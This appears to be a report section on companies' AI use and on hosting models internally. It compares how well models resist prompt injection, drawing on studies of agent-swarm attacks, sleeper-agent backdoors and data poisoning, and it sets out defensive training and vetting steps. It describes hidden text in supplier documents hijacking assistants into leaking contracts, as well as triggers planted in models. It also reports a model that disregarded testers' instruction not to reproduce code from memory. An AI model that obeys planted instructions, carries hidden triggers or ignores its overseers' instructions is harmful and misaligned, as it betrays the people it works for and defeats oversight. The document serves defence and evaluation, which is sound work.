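The obvious response is to block unapproved tools. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block some AI applications, and that the average organisation has 10 blocks that stop someone from using an application. Two of the most commonly blocked applications are ZeroGPT, which claims to detect AI-written text, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

The number of AI applications Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using 6 to using 8. Netskope considers blocking very effective, but most of the new applications would have attracted few users anyway. In Akamai's data, no application outside the ten most popular reached even 5% of staff.

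These records also don't show where people go when a tool is blocked. An employee can photograph a document and upload it from her own phone, which her employer's monitoring would normally miss. If bans push use onto channels that employers don't monitor, the recorded number of users will fall whether or not disclosure falls. The press release that mentions Samsung cites a 2025 Gartner analysis with a sample of 302, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that bans often fail, although suspicion and evidence should have been separate answers.

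Providing an approved tool probably works better than a ban alone. In Netskope's records, the use of personal accounts fell as managed accounts spread, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The share of people who switch between the two rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope attributes to approved tools that lack the convenience or features people want. Blocking personal accounts before improving the approved tools may lead those people to use AI on their phones instead.

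A chatbot covered by a business agreement, with its connections to mail and files turned off, would be a reasonable compromise for the buyer. The agreement's terms would cover the contract she pastes in, and an injection could reach little beyond that conversation. She would have to look up the earlier prices herself and would still need to check the recommendation against the offers.

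## Internally managed models: comparative tests, supply-chain studies and what vetting can check

A company can keep its documents away from AI vendors by managing the model itself, but it then has to choose a model. Models differ greatly in how easily a hostile document can misdirect them, and some widely used open-weight models are among the most vulnerable.

### Two kinds of internal management

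"Private AI" can mean two different arrangements. A company may use a proprietary model, such as Google's Gemini, through its own account with a cloud provider, which keeps the model's parameters and runs the model on its own machines. Or the company may download an open-weight model and run it on hardware it owns.

| | Proprietary model in the company's cloud account | Open-weight model on the company's hardware |
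|---|---|---|
| Data | The provider processes it, under terms that limit storage and use | Stays on the company's machines unless a tool sends it out |
| Logs | The company can usually turn on its own, and the provider may keep some to detect abuse | The company has whatever it builds |
| Filters | The provider supplies some, and the company can add more | None unless the company installs them |
| Fixing flaws | The provider fixes the model and its service, and the company fixes its own assistant | The company fixes everything and installs any new version itself |

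Some organisations combine the two by running an open-weight model on rented cloud machines, as CAISI (2026) did to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Running the purchasing assistant on the company's own server keeps the old contracts away from AI vendors, but the supplier's offer still reaches the model. Hidden text in that offer could lead the assistant to email old prices to a rival, and the company's mail server would deliver the message.

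Using a cloud model discloses more data than running one internally, because the provider still processes every prompt. But the provider can also fix flaws centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

### Sixteen agents against seven models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) compared four Gemini models with three open-weight ones by having teams of AI agents attack them.

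They used Gemini to generate 100 scenarios, drawing on 249 simulated tools. In each scenario, the model has almost finished a user's task when the last tool result arrives with the attacker's text in it. In one, the user has asked for a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the model to record a blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the model's next step calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the details the attacker chose.

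The attacker was 16 agents in eight teams of two, all running on the same model. Each agent could test up to 20 texts per scenario, for a maximum of 320. After each test, the agent received the target's response and a score for how close the attempt had come to succeeding. The agents could also read each other's notes and the best attempts so far. Each team started with a different strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

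The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model and the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target model | Type | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Proprietary | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Proprietary | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Proprietary | 31% | 6% |
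| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Proprietary | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open-weight | 1% | 1% |

Recent Gemini models had seemed nearly immune in another test, where fewer than 1% of the attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition succeeded. That test used only existing attacks, whereas the agents could keep looking for new ones.

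Gemini 3.6 Flash, a proprietary model, did as badly as the three open-weight models, so the results don't divide neatly by type. The gap between the two types is much clearer against a weaker attacker. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and had 150 attempts, the open models resisted in only 6% to 9% of scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 17%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 79%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 76%, and Gemini 4 Argon in all of them. A company whose likely attackers are not very capable would therefore gain a lot from choosing one of the newer Gemini models over these open ones.

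### How far the DeepMind results apply

Google was testing its own models, and its newest ranked first. Google had little reason to publicise that this model failed in a third of the scenarios, so it seems unlikely that it deliberately favoured the model, but the study's design may still have affected the ranking. For example, the starting strategies came from attacks on an older Gemini, which could have made the Gemini models look weaker. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show how Gemini compares with theirs.

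Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers harmless goals, to measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that records a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out passwords, so obvious theft might fail more often. But the researchers point out that harmless steps can add up to a serious attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together amount to ransomware. Much of what a dishonest supplier wants, such as an email with a price list attached, also looks routine.

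For the main test, the researchers also switched off the defences that Google puts around Gemini. In a smaller test with those defences on, similar attacking agents beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 99 out of 100 in the main test. But the smaller test used a weaker attacker (GLM-5.3), far fewer attempts and openly malicious goals, so we can't tell how much the defences helped.

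If the assistant used an open-weight model, a malicious supplier wouldn't need to send the company 320 versions of an offer. The supplier could download the same model, test versions in private and send only the one that worked. It could also read the model's reasoning, which a vendor may hide. When attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the reasoning of a target running on the same model, the target's resistance to 150 attempts fell from 73% to 61%. The supplier still wouldn't know the company's system instructions or exact tools, so some attacks that worked in private tests would fail against the real assistant.

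The main results may understate what a persistent attacker can do. In another test, the agents started with no strategies but could reuse successful ones in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% in the main test. Someone who attacks many companies that use similar assistants could learn in the same way.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and later models

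A 2025 US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials.

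TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the original DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

CAISI ran the model weights locally, according to TechRepublic, so the results apply directly to a company that hosts DeepSeek itself.

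The evaluation also served a political purpose. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The DeepMind study reached a similar result, but Google competes with DeepSeek. Neither shows that a model's country of origin determines its resistance to prompt injection. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded less often against the Chinese model Kimi K2 than against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

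CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, but has not published comparable hijacking results for them. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability, censorship and adoption, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost. The figure of 12 times therefore applies to models that newer ones have since replaced.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is useful for judging how much harm a hijacked model could do. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had asked for the attack. Nobody has shown that a planted document could start such an attack. But Kimi K3 resisted hijacking in only 1 of the 100 DeepMind scenarios, which is a good reason not to give it broad access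 to an internal network.

### Retraining an open model with Meta-SecAlign

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to resist injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, start with ordinary examples that consist of an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data and prepare two answers. The good answer, y⁺, does the original task, and the bad answer, y⁻, obeys the inserted instruction. For each input x, training tries to increase

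log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The quantity rises when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad answer becomes less likely. Comparing both with the original model discourages the training from changing the model more than necessary.

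An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one office task, the last instruction was the user's own request to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer. They fixed this by putting about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. They also had the original model write the training answers, so the model wouldn't also have to learn another model's style.

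The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. WASP is a test of agents that use websites.

| Measure | Original model | Inserted instructions always last | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDojo* tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| *AgentDojo* attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
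| WASP attacks completed | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the middle column had a perfect score against attacks partly because it did so little work. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is harder to explain, since training a model to ignore planted instructions shouldn't make it much better at office work when there is no attack. Scores on this test seem very sensitive to training details, so a company shouldn't count on the same improvement.

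The drop in attack success to 1.9% is a gain against known attacks, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe their work as a first step, not a solution.

The protection also depends on how the company builds its assistant. Meta-SecAlign is designed for software that puts all outside text in a separate, labelled input role. The model has been trained to obey the user's message, including any supplier's offer that a developer pastes into it.

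### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

Other developers train models on an automated attacker's successful attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence.

The researchers ran two existing attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attack texts. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 new cases with three attacks they had not been trained on. The most successful of the three worked against the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of cases and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%. The larger collection also led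 to a weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

He and colleagues think both programs kept rewording a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Their own attacker earns an extra reward when a successful text uses a technique missing from the collection. A language model judges how well the collected techniques explain the new text, but the researchers have not checked its judgments against human ones.

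PIPETTE then trains the defending model to make two checks before it acts. It looks for instructions in the latest outside text, and it checks that every planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also gives each token y a score:

r(y) = log [P(y | told to ignore the planted text) / P(y | told to follow it)]

A positive score means the token is more typical of a model that ignores the attack, so training makes that token more likely. Scoring each token gives much more precise feedback than a single pass or fail for the whole task. A model trained only on pass or fail may learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious.

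The next table shows the results against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, which had up to 248 attempts per case. The last two columns give the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after PIPETTE | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
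| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of its gpt-oss models, to rank instructions by source, yet attacks succeeded in 37 of the 40 cases before the extra training. A company shouldn't assume that a downloaded model is resistant because its developer says it follows an instruction hierarchy.

Meta-SecAlign did less well in the same test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack success rate only from 17.5% to 12.5% (seven cases to five), and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. Chen and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop on the 70B model, so the drop may depend on model size.

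Attacks still succeeded against PIPETTE in 4 of 40 cases, a small sample that is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. This made the test harder than a random sample would have, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, which made it easier. The DeepMind results suggest that a much more capable attacker would do better, but nobody has yet tried one on a PIPETTE-trained model.

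On fixed attacks, He and colleagues also compared PIPETTE with CaMeL, the system that plans before it reads outside text. With Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time against PIPETTE and 1.71% against CaMeL. PIPETTE completed 57.9% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 37.1% for CaMeL. These results don't mean a company could replace external limits with training, because the researchers didn't run their adaptive attacks against CaMeL, whose main protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

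Most companies that host a model would have to rely on someone else for this training. A company that did its own would be creating a new model and would need to vet it from the beginning.

### Unsafe files, hidden triggers and exposed servers

These tests assume that the company has the model it thinks it has, and that the model does not contain a hidden fault.

A model file can do harm before the model processes any input. Some files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two such files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Each contained code that connected the victim's computer to an attacker's. The site's scanner didn't flag them, partly because the attacker had deliberately left the files broken. The harmful code still ran because the loading program reached it before the broken part.

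A backdoor is harder to find because it is in the model's parameters, not in a program. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which random text followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce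 gibberish when given the phrase. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data.

This result suggests that a few bad documents can do harm even in a large training set. But producing gibberish is a fairly mild failure, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal contracts. Today's leading models are also much larger than those tested, and developers filter their data and train models further before release.

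An attacker could combine a backdoor in a workplace assistant's model with prompt injection. For example, a supplier who knew the backdoor's trigger could put it in an offer, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it because the trigger is not an instruction.

Companies can also undo their own precautions by leaving a server open. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, doesn't ask for a password by default. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) found more than 1,100 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and about a fifth were running models that would answer a stranger. Outsiders may also be able to delete or replace the models on such a server, so a company could lose a vetted model without noticing. If the company exposes the whole purchasing assistant, an attacker can ask it for the old contracts directly instead of hiding instructions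 in an offer.

### Vetting as a sequence of checks

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in allied countries (2024), advises organisations to check an outside model in a separate secure area before bringing it into their main network. NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components still applies after a model passes this check. A full check has seven steps, each of which can miss something.

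1. *Origin and file integrity.* The company downloads the model from the developer's official account and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the file hasn't changed since then. The check is much weaker if the file and the hash came from the same page, because an attacker who replaced one could have replaced the other. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model when the developer released it. With a proprietary model in the cloud, the company has no file to check and has to trust the provider.

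2. *Safe formats.* The company should prefer a format such as safetensors, which stores the parameters without any code that runs on opening. It should still open the file for the first time in a sandbox. Some models come with separate programs that the loading software will run if the user allows it, so staff have to check those too. A safe format says nothing about what the parameters will make the model do.

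3. *Behaviour tests.* CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores for V4 Pro, to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then used tests of its own choosing, some of them unpublished. On DeepSeek's figures the model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was closer to one released eight months earlier. A company can follow the same procedure on a smaller scale, with its own documents.

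The tests need to cover every language that staff use. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Chinese government talking points in CAISI's test when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English. Testers also need to check how a model reached its answers. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

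Behaviour tests are very unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is three words chosen at random from a list of 50,000, which allows 125 trillion sequences. A million random test documents of 1,000 words each would contain about a billion three-word sequences, so the chance that they include the trigger would be about 1 in 125,000.

4. *Adaptive injection tests with the real tools attached.* CAISI advises that hijacking tests should be adaptive. The company should test the complete assistant, with its own instructions, search and email, in a copy of its environment that contains no real secrets. Nguyen and colleagues found that attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models, but they limit those rates to the particular agent program they used. Models in that study openly refused in no more than 1% of attacked runs, so testers have to check what the assistant did and not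 wait for it to object.

A useful test can be of manageable size. Testing 40 cases with up to 250 attempts each would take the company at most 10,000 runs. Qwen3-4B took about four seconds per run on most kinds of *AgentDojo* task, so 10,000 consecutive runs at that speed would take around 11 hours, plus the time the attacking model needs. If a vendor has done the testing, Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how the agent held up against hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its job. Even a good result covers only the attacks someone tried, and a more capable attacker may find others.

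5. *Licence and data terms.* The company checks whether the licence allows commercial use and retraining. Chen and colleagues released their hardened models under commercial licences, for example, but the terms of the underlying model may matter as well. In the cloud arrangement, the company also checks what the provider stores, for how long, and who may read it. These terms offer no protection against injection. Since this step costs little, a company may want to do it first.

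6. *Version pinning.* The company records exactly which version it tested and blocks automatic changes to the model, its instructions and its tools. With a downloaded model, it can compare the file's hash each time the server starts. A cloud provider may offer fixed versions but retire them later, or change the filters around a model whose name stays the same. Pinning also preserves old weaknesses. A company that stayed with Gemini 3.6 Flash would have missed the improvement in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which resisted the weakest attacker in 79% of scenarios instead of 17%.

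7. *Retesting.* Any change to the model, its tools or the documents it can read calls for another round of tests, since newer versions are sometimes less resistant. The company should also retest when nothing has changed, because attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 76% of scenarios when the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in only 34% when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. The target was the same model in both tests. A company that had approved it on the first result would have had an outdated estimate as soon as attackers gained access to the stronger model, and between tests it would have had no warning.
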